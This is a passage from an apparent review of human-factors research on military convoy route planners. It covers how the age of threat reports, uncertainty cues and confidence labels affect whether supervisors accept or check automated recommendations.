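The half-lives differ by a factor of five within the same country and war, so a value measured in one city may be badly wrong in another. They also depend on the assumptions about the background. In Mosul, the estimated delay varied widely between versions of the model. The records covered civilian deaths from all kinds of violence and gave only the day of each incident, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the threat from one group beside a road fades.

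Both studies measure how likely attackers are to strike again. A planner also needs to know how likely a reported threat is to still be there. A bomb that someone has seen but nobody has cleared is dangerous even if the attackers never return. Once it explodes, it is no longer a danger, though the explosion may be a sign of others to come.

To measure how long threats persist, an army could recheck places where threats were sighted. For example, patrols might return to 100 places about four hours after someone saw gunmen there, and find gunmen still present at 40. If the standing risk is negligible, the half-life is 4 / log₂(100/40), or about 3 hours. The patrols would have to choose the places at random, because the estimate would be too long if they checked only the sightings that seemed most serious or recorded only the threats they found. The army would also need separate estimates for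 different kinds of threat, and new ones when the enemy changed its habits.

### Clock time or age

Supervisors who see an observation time still have to work out how old it is. Hua tested three ways of showing this on weather radar images, with 21 participants recruited on the University of Oklahoma's campus:

- The direct age gave the delay as a number, such as "-3mins".
- The clock was a drawing of a clock face, with the time between the observation and the present shaded in red.
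- The UTC stamp gave the observation time and the current time in digits. (UTC is the standard time used in aviation.)

Participants saw two images side by side for 10 seconds and chose the more recent one. Each participant did 45 trials per stamp, with delays of up to 29 minutes. Guessing would give 50 percent correct.

| Stamp | Correct, delay of 1–9 min | Correct, 10–19 min | Correct, 20–29 min | Average response time |
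|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct age | 96% | 94% | 90% | 2.0 s |
| Clock | 84% | 81% | 59% | 2.6 s |
| UTC | 79% | 69% | 75% | 3.4 s |

(The dissertation prints 9.48 percent for the direct age at the longest delays, but the overall average shows that this should be 90.48.)

The direct age was clearly the best of the three. With the clock face, participants could compare small red areas fairly well, but did little better than guess when the areas were large. The UTC stamp was slowest because participants had to do two subtractions and then compare the results.

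That task probably exaggerates the weakness of clock times. It required two subtractions, which suggests that each image had its own current time. On a supervisor's map, all reports share the same current time, so the report with the later timestamp is always newer. But a supervisor usually has to judge whether a single report is too old to rely on, which does require subtracting its timestamp from the current time. The experiment did not test that judgement or include ages of several hours, for which "-190mins" might be harder to interpret than "3 h 10 min".

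A clock time has the advantage of staying correct after the message is sent. If headquarters sends "gunmen seen an hour ago" at 10:00 and the supervisor reads it at noon, the age is wrong by two hours, but "gunmen seen at 09:00" is still right. Messages and radio calls should therefore give the clock time, and the map can calculate the age from it and show both, as in "Seen 09:00 (3 h ago)". The age will still be wrong if the time used to calculate it is wrong. The cockpit displays in the NTSB's alert showed ages in minutes, which were easy to read but incorrect.

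### Making old reports look old

Showing a report's age as a number helps only if the supervisor uses it. Hua cites an experiment in which pilots generally agreed that the age of the information was fairly apparent, but half of them did not use it in their decisions. An old image can also look as sharp as a new one. Aviation Week describes research by US aviation regulators in which sharper radar images seemed likely to encourage pilots to fly around or between storms.

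*Techniques for Managing Stale Mission Information through Card-Based Interfaces* (von Kelsch, Kane and Muller, 2017) describes ways to make old information look different in planning software that presents mission data on digital cards. An old card can look worn, as a paper one would, to hint that someone should check it. Cards can also carry explicit signs, such as expiry dates. An icon beside a card's title can show that several items on it are out of date, and highlighting can mark the outdated values. Other versions change the card's border, background colour or position on the screen. The designers carried out only preliminary, informal evaluations, so it is unclear which of these signs people notice or whether they prompt anyone to update the data.

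Simpler versions are already used to track vehicles and people. On WFTAK, a map application for US wildfire crews, an icon turns grey if no new position has arrived in the last five minutes. Users can change that limit. Think GIS's *Hide Unresponsive Units* describes a fleet map on which a vehicle that stops reporting might turn grey after 5 minutes and disappear after 30. Zello, a communications service, bases the limit on how often each device should report. A device's dot changes colour when its position is more than one and a half reporting intervals old, which is 15 seconds for a device that reports every 10 seconds.

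These rules suit things that send their own position, because silence from a truck that normally reports every few seconds is a sign of trouble. Gunmen and bombs don't report their positions, so the limit has to be based on how long the threat is likely to last. If the risk from a buried bomb has a half-life of 7 days, a five-minute limit would grey out its icon while more than 99.9 percent of the risk remained. The same limit would be about right for a drone. A designer could fade each icon according to the number of half-lives that have passed, so that equally faded icons represent threats that have lost the same share of their extra risk.

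Removing an old icon is riskier, because a supervisor may take the empty space to mean someone has checked the road and found it clear. The display could keep a hollow outline, with the time of the last sighting, until someone confirms the threat has gone. But icons that never expire cause clutter and needless detours. Schmidt describes this problem in *MMA Data/Perimeters*, on a forum for users of a related map application in Colorado. Areas that his team drew and shared stayed on the map until a user deleted them by hand, even when they were no longer relevant.

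### Should the planner or the supervisor discount old reports?

Fading an icon doesn't change the recommendation if the planner still counts the report at full strength. The display and the route can then contradict each other, with a long detour around a threat that has almost faded from the map. For the gunmen at noon, a designer could choose between three approaches:

| Approach | Recommended route | Sample display line |
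|---|---|---|
| Show the age, no discount | B | "Take B. Gunmen on A, seen 09:00 (3 h ago)." |
| Discount without saying so | A | "Take A." |
| Discount and say so | A | "Take A. Gunmen seen there 09:00 (3 h ago). Risk now counted as 2%, was 4%. At 4%, B is better." |

Showing only the age lets the supervisor use knowledge that the planner lacks, such as how long gunmen usually stay in that district. But the supervisor then has to estimate the remaining risk and compare it with 15 minutes of extra driving, and people find this kind of projection difficult. In a second experiment, Hua gave 30 student pilots delayed radar images of a storm and its speed, and asked them to estimate its current and future distance. They tended to underestimate the current distance, which is a cautious error, but when the delay was long and the storm was moving fast, they overestimated the future distance, which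 is dangerous. In the first of Wright and colleagues' two convoy experiments, participants wrongly accepted more detours when the display gave report times as well as the planner's reasons than when it gave the reasons alone.

If the planner discounts old reports without showing that it does, its arithmetic is consistent but the supervisor can't follow it. At 11:05, the recommendation changes from B to A although nothing on the map has moved, which could look like a fault. A supervisor who doesn't know that the planner has already allowed for the sighting's age may also discount it again. In this example, A would then seem better after just over an hour instead of after 2.1 hours.

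The third approach is the best of the three on these grounds, although neither of Hua's experiments tested it. The planner does the calculation, and the supervisor can see the assumption behind it and disagree. At noon, B would still be the better route if the half-life were longer than about 4.3 hours, so a supervisor who knows the gunmen have dug in has good reason to reject A. The display could let the supervisor mark the gunmen as "likely to stay". The planner would then use a longer half-life for that report instead of treating the refusal as a one-off.

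The planner can also show in advance when its advice will change. At 11:00, the display might read, "Take B. Advice changes to A at 11:05 unless a new report arrives." The supervisor could then wait five minutes or have a drone check the road again. The drone check would be better than relying on either the sighting or the formula. If the convoy takes the detour immediately, the planner should compare the routes again from the convoy's new position, including the time needed to turn back.

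## Showing uncertainty and confidence in a recommended route

Even a recent threat report can be false, and a detour's travel time can be uncertain when every report is true. Designers can show this uncertainty with a cue, such as a word, a number, a range or a mark on the map. They have to decide what the cue describes as well as how it looks. Experiments that seem to disagree about whether uncertainty cues help have often tested cues that described different things.

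### What a cue can describe

In the earlier convoy example, the choice is between Route A, the main road with two suspected bombs, and Route B, the longer detour. A drone has photographed the first bomb, but the only evidence for the second is a phone call with an even chance of being false. The planner counts both bombs as real and recommends B. It expects B to take 55 minutes, though anything from 52 to 68 is possible.

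A cue could describe doubt about an input (whether the second bomb exists), doubt about the outcome (when the convoy will arrive) or the planner's confidence in its advice (whether B is really the better route). Each can take several forms. These examples are invented:

| What is in doubt | In words | As a number | As a range | On the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: second bomb | "Second bomb unconfirmed." | "50% chance that second bomb is real." | "Bomb is 500 to 700 m past checkpoint 4." | Half-transparent icon inside a wide circle |
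| Outcome: travel time on B | "Detour may run late." | "10% chance of taking over 65 minutes." | "52 to 68 minutes." | Stretch of road where the convoy could be at noon |
| Advice: whether B is best | "Low confidence in B." | "50% confident in B." | "Advice like this is right 40 to 60% of the time." | Dashed line for B instead of a solid one |

Confidence in a recommendation can be high even when the outcome is very uncertain. If both bombs are real, B is better than A even if B takes 68 minutes. If the second bomb does not exist, A's total cost falls from 80.8 to 60.4, and A is better even if B takes only 52 minutes. The uncertainty in B's travel time therefore does not affect which route is better. The planner's confidence in B is 50 percent, the chance that the phone call was true.

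When many inputs are uncertain, software could estimate confidence in the recommended route by randomly varying the inputs thousands of times and counting how often that route ranks first. The estimate reflects only the uncertainties someone has entered. If headquarters has learned that engineers cleared both bombs but nobody has entered this into the software, the estimate will not change.

Low confidence can also mean that two routes are almost tied. The 52-minute road in an earlier example had nearly the same total cost as Route B. A planner with uncertain estimates for both would be about 50 percent confident that B was better, but the supervisor would lose almost nothing on average by choosing either. The planner's confidence is also 50 percent when comparing Routes A and B, but the choice between them matters more.

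Tatasciore and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty about the environment from confidence in the advice. Someone who learns that fog might affect a vehicle's speed still has to work out whether this could change the recommendation. A confidence rating is an overall judgment of the recommendation, so it might help a busy supervisor decide when to check the planner's reasons closely.

The best format depends partly on what is uncertain. Words are quick to read, but "somewhat confident" could mean 55 percent to one person and 85 percent to another. A range can show which way an estimate is likely to be wrong. For example, the convoy could be 13 minutes late but only 3 minutes early, which a single number would not show. A mark on the map can show where the uncertainty applies, but it must not resemble a mark with another meaning. If faded icons already stand for old reports, a half-transparent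 icon for an unconfirmed bomb will confuse people.

### Two experiments on defending a base

The pie charts and columns described earlier came from two experiments in which people used unmanned vehicles to defend a base. In the first, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students directed six vehicles and chose between the planner's recommended Plan A and its backup, Plan B. For each mission they also received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant.

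Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of every eight. The first display gave only the basic plan. The second added reasons, in text and in the pie charts. The third marked what was uncertain by making wedges and vehicle icons transparent, and added lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, gives the main results. The last column is calculated from the other two:

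| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have made five correct decisions. Adding reasons increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points, while correct acceptances rose by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. If the cue had only made people more suspicious, they would also have rejected more good advice. Based on these averages, d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, rose from about 1.6 to 2.1, and the bias towards accepting fell by about half.

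Each participant saw only three bad recommendations per display, so an improvement of 14 percentage points amounts to less than half a mission per person. Mercado and colleagues detected no increase in response time or in workload, which they measured both objectively and with a questionnaire.

Bhaskara credits the uncertainty information with encouraging people to question bad advice. But the third display added both projections and uncertainty, which together make up SAT level 3, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

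*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a second experiment on base defence that added projections and uncertainty in separate steps. The missions followed the same pattern as before, but the simplest display now included reasons. The second display added projections, such as which aircraft would arrive first, and the third added uncertainty. The uncertainty text named an unknown, such as how long a search would take, and gave the assumption the planner had used in its place, such as that searchers would find the man quickly.

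| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | Reasons helped; uncertainty added little | Highest with uncertainty |
| Correct rejections | Highest with uncertainty | Highest with uncertainty |
| Response time | No difference | Longer with uncertainty than with reasons alone |
| Workload | No difference | No difference |
| Perceived usability | Highest with uncertainty | Highest with projections, lowest with uncertainty |

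In the second experiment, correct acceptances and correct rejections were both significantly more common with the fullest display than with reasons alone. But the fullest display added projections as well as uncertainty, so this comparison also can't isolate the effect of uncertainty. Together, the two experiments show that level 3 information can help people who already have the planner's reasons. The uncertainty information probably contributed, since it made up most of what the third display added in the first experiment, and the gain was mainly in rejecting bad advice. A display with reasons and uncertainty but no projections would have tested this more clearly.

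The reason the cues helped is not obvious, because the planner lacked the information that made Plan A wrong and so could not have detected the mistake. The cues may have prompted people to recheck the intelligence messages. A stated assumption is especially easy to check against a message. For example, if the plan is based on a quick search and headquarters reports that the man has hidden in a forest, the supervisor can see why the plan may fail.

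Showing uncertainty helped people make better decisions but did not consistently increase their trust. In the second experiment, people trusted the planner's suggestions most when the display showed projections without uncertainty, though they trusted its analysis most when uncertainty was added. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which summarises two studies of displays based on the SAT model, also found that trust stopped rising when uncertainty was added. A designer who relied on users' preferences to choose a display could have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

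### Uncertainty about a robot's surroundings

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested uncertainty cues with people who only had to monitor a ground robot that travels with soldiers on foot. Three groups of 15 students watched the robot move across a map and answered questions about what was happening. The first group saw the state of the robot's battery and other resources. The second also saw zones where the terrain, enemy fire or radio jamming might affect the robot. The third saw all of this plus projected resources, and the opacity of each zone showed whether it was certain.

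The third group did no better than the second on the questions that both could answer. Its workload score was slightly higher (41 versus 37 out of 100), but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports a later experiment with the same robot. Each participant used four displays, which let the researchers add projections and uncertainty separately. Red blocks showed expected resource use. One solid block and one half-transparent block meant that use would certainly be at least low and might be moderate. Projections improved participants' understanding of the robot's reasons and their predictions of what would happen to it. Adding uncertainty brought no further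 improvement, and workload did not differ between the displays.

Bhaskara takes an earlier report of this experiment as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people. The evidence is weak, because scores with the fullest display did not differ significantly from those with any other display. Participants answered questions about the robot's status, reasons and expected results but did not have to accept or reject a plan, so the experiment was unlikely to show the benefit of a cue that helps people question a recommendation.

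### Showing the planner's confidence

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence information separately from reasons and projections. In their study, 131 students did the vehicle-choice task described earlier, each completing 100 missions with a simpler display and 100 with a fuller one. After every mission, they learned whether the planner had been right.

The simpler display showed how much weight the planner gave to each criterion. The fuller one also had bar charts showing how the planner had calculated each vehicle's scores. If rain slowed a vehicle, a rain symbol appeared above its bar with the number of minutes the rain added. Participants could spot a mistake by noticing a missing symbol or a wrong number. The researchers included some missions with errors too small to change the answer, so that participants wouldn't reject a plan as soon as they found any mistake.

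Sixty-seven of the students also saw whether the planner was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers explained in training that these terms meant 90 and 60 percent confidence. The other 64 students saw no confidence information.

| Display | Confidence shown | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | d′ | c | Time per correct decision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
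| Simpler | No | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 |
| Simpler | Yes | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 11.4 |
| Fuller | No | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 |
| Fuller | Yes | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 10.7 |

With the fuller display, participants decided faster, told good advice from bad more accurately, reported less workload and trusted the planner slightly more. They became more accurate almost entirely by accepting more good advice. In all four rows, participants accepted about 7 of the 25 bad recommendations in each block, even when the bar charts showed the mistake. The negative values of c also show that participants leaned more towards accepting recommendations with the fuller display.

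Confidence information made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. This was not because people ignored it. The group that had it behaved differently depending on the label. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others and from how often the planner was right:

| Display | Planner's confidence | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions | Correct if accepting everything |
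|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | Somewhat | 85% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| Simpler | Highly | 89% | 62% | 86% | 90% |
| Fuller | Somewhat | 89% | 75% | 83% | 60% |
| Fuller | Highly | 93% | 67% | 90% | 90% |

When the planner's advice was labelled highly confident, people accepted more of it, both good and bad, and decided faster, taking about 10.3 seconds per correct decision instead of 12.0. When it was labelled only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both. The labels changed how willing people were to accept advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that each label appeared equally often, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

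### Why the confidence labels did not help

Poor calibration cannot be the explanation, because the confidence labels were as accurate as they could be. In each block, the planner was right in exactly 45 of the 50 missions where it was labeled highly confident and 30 of the 50 where it was labeled somewhat confident. The "somewhat confident" label accompanied 20 of the planner's 25 mistakes, but also 30 of its 75 good recommendations.

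People who already check the advice have little to gain from labels like these. Signal detection theory gives the lean that produces the most correct decisions when all mistakes are equally bad. If P is the chance that the advice is good, the best value is:

c = ln[(1 − P) / P] / d′

With a sensitivity (d′) of 1.83, the best response criterion (c) is −0.60 when the planner is right 75 percent of the time and its advice has no confidence labels. With labels, the best c is −1.20 for "highly confident" advice and −0.22 for "somewhat confident" advice. Participants averaged about −0.53 and −0.23, respectively. They were therefore close to the best criterion for "somewhat confident" advice, but they checked and rejected "highly confident" advice too often to get the best possible score.

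Even perfect use of the confidence labels would have improved decisions only slightly. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a person with the best possible tendency to accept or reject advice would decide correctly 85.7 percent of the time without labels and 87.5 percent with them. That person would also accept about 61 percent of the bad advice labeled high confidence. If accepting bad advice could mean driving over a bomb, such a small improvement would not justify the risk.

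McGuirl and Sarter found more benefit in a 2006 study of pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the larger benefit partly to the icing system's poor accuracy when its confidence was low. It was right on only 25 percent of those trials, so a pilot who always disagreed with low-confidence advice would usually be right. Some pilots did this, and so rejected the good advice too. In the vehicle task, the planner was right 60 percent of the time when less confident, so neither confidence label justified rejecting its advice without checking.

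The labels might have helped more if participants had been busier. In the vehicle task, they had up to 25 seconds and nothing else to do. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in some earlier studies, alarms with graded levels of likelihood helped when people also had a second task. The second table above suggests how a label could save effort. With the simpler display, a person who accepted all highly confident advice without reading it would have been right 90 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people who checked, and could have spent those ten seconds watching a camera. However, that person would have accepted all five bad recommendations, while the people who checked caught about three of them.

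The labels also didn't show where a mistake might be, because the researchers assigned them to missions at random within the fixed totals. "Somewhat confident" didn't refer to a particular patch of rain or a fuel calculation. The researchers had expected lower confidence to prompt people to check the bar charts, where they could find the mistake. If it did, it didn't help much. With the lower label, participants rejected 75 percent of bad advice with the fuller display and 74 percent with the simpler one.

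Changing the format might not solve these problems. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from software. They tried a numerical rating of signal strength, odds such as 39:1, and a percentage. None of these improved how people used the software's advice. The task is far simpler than planning a route, but the result suggests that replacing "somewhat confident" with "60%" would not be enough.

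A planner in the field will rarely be as well calibrated as the one in this experiment. To check its calibration, an army could group past recommendations by their stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. This takes a lot of data. If 45 of 50 recommendations marked 90 percent confident turn out right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. It may also be hard to find out which recommendations were right, because when a convoy takes the detour, nobody may ever learn whether there was a bomb on the main road. A planner that is well calibrated in one district may also be less so in another where informants are less reliable.

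### Saying which part may be wrong

Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, tested a warning about one of three automated systems. In a 42-minute simulation, 271 US naval aviation trainees used the systems to help them supervise several drones. The trainees were not told at the start that the systems differed in reliability. Halfway through, an alert warned them that the least reliable system might falter.

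After the alert, performance improved with that system but got worse with one of the others, and there was no improvement overall. The trainees may have shifted their attention from another system to the one in the alert. Practice or tiredness could also explain some of the changes between the two halves of the mission. Devlin and colleagues conclude that warnings should be specific, but designed with their side effects on the rest of the task in mind.

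A route display could have the same problem. A warning that the second bomb report may be false will probably make the supervisor look away from the cameras to check the message window. The planner could reduce this distraction by including the report's source and time in the warning, or by offering a button that asks headquarters to confirm the report. It could also leave out warnings about doubts that would not change the route. In the convoy example, the supervisor would gain nothing by checking an equally doubtful third report of a bomb on a road that neither route uses.

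### Uncertainty on a map

A map can show uncertainty across a whole area, including places where nobody has taken measurements. *Perceiving uncertainty* (2026) describes a pilot study of such maps for underwater vehicles. Eighteen participants completed 108 trials in which they drew paths around marine dangers on a contour map showing how uncertain the depth data were.

The software estimated this uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a method that fills in values between measurements and calculates how far each estimate could be off. In a common version, the uncertainty at a distance d from a single exact measurement is:

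standard deviation = s × √(1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²))

Here s is how much depths vary where nobody has measured, and ℓ is the distance over which the seabed changes. If s is 4 metres and ℓ is 100 metres, the standard deviation is 1.9 metres when 50 metres away from the measurement and 3.2 metres when 100 metres away. If the designer sets ℓ to 200 metres instead, the standard deviation at 50 metres falls to 1.0 metres with no new data. An uncertainty map therefore depends on assumptions, as the cost map does.

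The researchers varied such settings and measured how often participants redrew their paths. The contour setting lowered the redraw rate, though with a slight U-shape. The variance setting had an inverted U-shaped effect, which would mean people redrew most often at moderate values, yet the researchers also credit moderate values with reducing ambiguity and improving performance. Redrawing is hard to interpret because people may redraw a path when the map confuses them or when it helps them find a better one. An AI character also tried to make participants doubt their performance, which added another influence on their choices. The study had 18 participants, so it is mainly useful for designing a larger one.

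For a convoy, a similar map could shade areas that scouts have not visited recently. The supervisor could then send a drone there or draw a path through better-known ground. Shading would be less useful if the supervisor could only accept or reject the route.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) compares two ways to show uncertainty about individual objects on a military command map. Software had identified possible targets, and the display gave the probability that each identification was correct. One version showed the probability on a label that was always visible. The other showed a dot, and users had to move the pointer over it to see the details. The simulation paused at decision points so that researchers could test users' situation awareness.

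Awareness was highest with the labels, which users could read without searching for them. The study tested only two designs on a small sample of users, so the result is tentative. It also concerned the identity of targets rather than the choice of a route. A different design might work better on a crowded map, because labels on forty threats could hide the roads. For a route recommendation, the display could label only the few reports that would change the planner's choice.

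### Which cue the supervisor can act on

In the convoy example, the supervisor can accept Route B, refuse it and take Route A, or check the second bomb report before choosing. Suppose headquarters can confirm or cancel the report before the convoy reaches the turning. The planner counted both bombs as real, but allowing for the even chance that the second one is not there, the average total costs are:

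| Supervisor's action | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Accept B immediately | 65.1 |
| Refuse B and take A | 70.6 |
| Ask headquarters, then take the better route | 62.7 |

The best action is to ask headquarters, but "50% confident in B" does not show the supervisor that this is an option. It makes the two routes look equally good, and some supervisors would refuse B, even though refusing is the worst of the three actions. "Second bomb unconfirmed. If false, A is better" describes the same doubt and shows what to ask. The supervisor may also know something about the source, such as that the same caller has given false reports before.

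Showing uncertainty about the outcome is useful when it affects a decision the supervisor has to make. If a unit needs supplies within an hour, an estimated travel time of 52 to 68 minutes is a good reason to warn the unit that the convoy may be late. If there is no deadline, the range gives the supervisor more to read without helping with a decision. Confidence information is most useful for choosing which recommendations to check when there is no time to check them all. It helps with this only if low confidence means a much higher chance of error, and only for errors the planner can predict.

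No experiment has compared these three kinds of cue in the same routing task. The best available evidence favours telling supervisors which input is uncertain, what the planner has assumed about it, and how the route would change if that assumption were wrong. In the base-defence experiments, statements about particular unknowns accompanied better decisions. In the vehicle task, a well-calibrated statement of confidence in the whole recommendation did not improve decisions. This difference may be partly due to the tasks as well as the cues, because the first planner's mistakes came from missing intelligence and the second's from faulty calculations. A fair test would use the same routes and errors for two groups, show one "50% confident" and the other "second bomb unconfirmed", and let both call headquarters.

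## What makes supervisors accept or override a recommendation

Before accepting or overriding a route, a supervisor has to decide whether to check it, for example by searching the message window, comparing the planner's figures with the map, or calling headquarters. Checking takes time and attention, and usually only confirms that the planner was right. A supervisor who skips it may be careless, or may have judged correctly that it wasn't worth the effort.

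### When checking pays

Checking a recommendation pays when:

P(advice wrong) × P(check finds it) × loss > cost of checking

The loss is the harm from following bad advice, measured in the same units as the burden of checking. Suppose the planner is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check finds 80 percent of its errors, and following a bad route is as bad as losing 60 minutes. A check is then worth up to 0.10 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes. If the planner is wrong 3 percent of the time, the same check is worth only about 1.4 minutes.

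A supervisor who needs two minutes for a check should therefore check the first planner's advice and accept the second's unread. Over 100 recommendations, the averages would be:

| | Wrong 10% of the time, always checked | Wrong 3% of the time, never checked |
|---|---|---|
| Bad routes recommended | 10 | 3 |
| Bad routes accepted | 2 | 3 |
| Loss from bad routes (min) | 120 | 180 |
| Time spent checking (min) | 200 | 0 |
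| Total cost (min) | 320 | 180 |

The more reliable planner gives the better overall result, but the supervisor accepts every bad route it proposes, compared with one in five of the other planner's bad routes. An experimenter counting incorrect acceptances would record severe automation bias, although not checking was the right policy on these figures. This may partly explain the pattern described in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), in which reliable software can lead people to accept more bad advice and unreliable software can lead them to reject more good advice.

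Accepting the more reliable planner's advice without checking it stops being the right policy when the stakes rise. If a bad route counts as a loss of 300 minutes because it may lead past a bomb, a check on that planner is worth 7.2 minutes. A supervisor who has got used to accepting its advice on safe roads would need to start checking again.

The inequality assumes that a check never does harm. Suppose that checking good advice leads the supervisor to reject it 5 percent of the time, and each wrong rejection loses 20 minutes. This lowers the value of checking the first planner by about 0.9 minutes, to 3.9 minutes. The value of checking the second falls by slightly more, to only about half a minute. The average time lost to wrong rejections is nearly the same however good the planner is, but a better planner makes fewer errors to catch.

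Supervisors also have to estimate a planner's error rate from experience. A planner that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of getting all of its first 20 recommendations right, and a supervisor who has seen only those might reasonably think it almost never fails.

Shortening the check makes it worthwhile at much lower error rates. If a wrong recommendation loses 60 minutes, a 15-second check that finds 80 percent of errors is worthwhile even if the planner is wrong only once in 190 recommendations. Putting the relevant message from headquarters next to the recommendation could therefore encourage checking more than reminding supervisors to be careful.

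### When mistakes cost more

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with help from software that was sometimes wrong. A financial incentive scheme made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but paid a financial penalty for using it. Each participant had one of two displays, which differed in transparency.

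On high-risk missions, participants checked more often and were more likely to reject bad advice, as the inequality predicts. They also reported higher workload. The increase in checking suggests that they were not just becoming more suspicious in general.

The more transparent display did not make decisions more accurate or change workload. People who had it used the calculator less and, unlike the others, did not slow down on high-risk missions. Loft and colleagues regard this as a benefit because people spent less effort with no loss of accuracy. The display may have provided some of the information that people would otherwise have got from the calculator.

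Replacing one check with another is riskier if the new one depends on the planner. A supervisor who adds up the travel times independently can find a mistake in the planner's arithmetic, but a supervisor who reads the planner's total will find it only if the total looks wrong. Neither method will reveal a missing report; for that, the supervisor needs the message from headquarters.

### Letting people choose how much detail they see

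If detail is useful only for some decisions, supervisors could ask for it when they need it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which reports two experiments using the vehicle-choice task described earlier and much the same simpler and fuller displays. The planner was right 80 percent of the time. They expected people who asked for the detail to read it more thoroughly.

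In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. The software assigned one of the two displays for 100 of them, in random order, and the participant chose the display for the other 50. Before each mission, participants had six seconds to look at the map, without the vehicles' scores or the planner's advice, and then rated how difficult the mission looked. Each mission had a low-risk or high-risk label, and mistakes on high-risk missions cost participants more of their bonus.

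| Display | Good advice accepted | Bias towards agreeing (c; lower means stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 88% | −0.30 |
| Fuller | 92% | −0.48 |
| Participant's choice | 91% | −0.42 |

Participants accepted more good advice when they had the fuller display or could choose between the displays than when they had the simpler one. They were not significantly better at rejecting bad advice or at telling good advice from bad. They rejected bad advice most often with the simpler display, though the difference could be due to chance.

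The stronger bias may have been justified. For a planner that is right 80 percent of the time and a person with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, roughly the level in the earlier vehicle experiment, the formula from the discussion of confidence labels gives a best c of about −0.77. If all mistakes were equally serious, participants should have leaned even further towards accepting. On a road where wrongly accepting a route could lead to the loss of a truck, the best c would be closer to zero or even positive.

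Participants chose the fuller display on only 39 percent of missions, although requesting it carried no penalty, it appeared without delay and it added little clutter. The researchers chose to minimize these drawbacks because people in a pilot study had been reluctant to ask for detail. Participants asked for the fuller display more often when a mission looked difficult. They rated the missions where they asked for it at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for those where they kept the simpler display. But they did not ask significantly less often on low-risk missions (37 percent) than on high-risk ones (40 percent). The risk label did not affect accuracy either.

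This conflicts with the checking inequality and Loft and colleagues' finding that people checked more when mistakes were expensive. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method of setting the stakes, and doubt that the result arose simply because participants saw little risk. One difference is that the calculator in the earlier experiment cost money, so participants had to decide whether each check was worth the price. When checking takes only mental effort, people may decide whether to check based more on how hard the task feels.

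To make the task in the second experiment more like their earlier ones, the researchers removed the preview and the risk labels and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, the 88 participants started with the simpler display and could click for more, which they did on 43 percent of missions. They again accepted more good advice with the fuller display or a choice than with the simpler display, but did not reject more bad advice. The difference in overall sensitivity fell just short of significance. Participants decided faster with the fuller display than with the simpler one, and trust was higher with a choice than with the simpler display.

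Neither experiment found that choosing improved accuracy compared with either assigned display. People differed greatly in how they used the choice, and of the 161 participants in the two experiments, 33 never asked for more detail and 16 asked every time. In the first experiment, participants reported higher workload after the block in which they could choose, perhaps because choosing took effort. The second experiment measured workload after every mission and found no significant difference.

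The effect of asking for detail is hard to isolate because people tended to ask on the harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. Missions that look hard to a person are also not always the ones where the planner is likely to be wrong, and the display did not show which recommendations were doubtful. Tatasciore and colleagues found in 2024 that confidence labels, which could flag such recommendations, did not improve accuracy.

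Other studies give mixed support for letting people choose what information they see. In one study cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could ask for detail did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately. But when Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) had people decide whether to salt roads against frost, those who could request any of several forecasts did worse than those who received a particular set. Choosing what to read was an extra task, and many people requested more than they needed.

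Neither new experiment clearly showed that the fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad, so Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results with those of four earlier experiments using the same or a similar task. On average, people with the fuller display accepted more good advice, told good advice from bad more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the planner more. They were also more biased towards agreeing, and did not reject significantly more bad advice. The fuller display is therefore a good way to reduce needless refusals, but not a reliable way to stop supervisors accepting bad routes.

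### Feedback meant to correct trust

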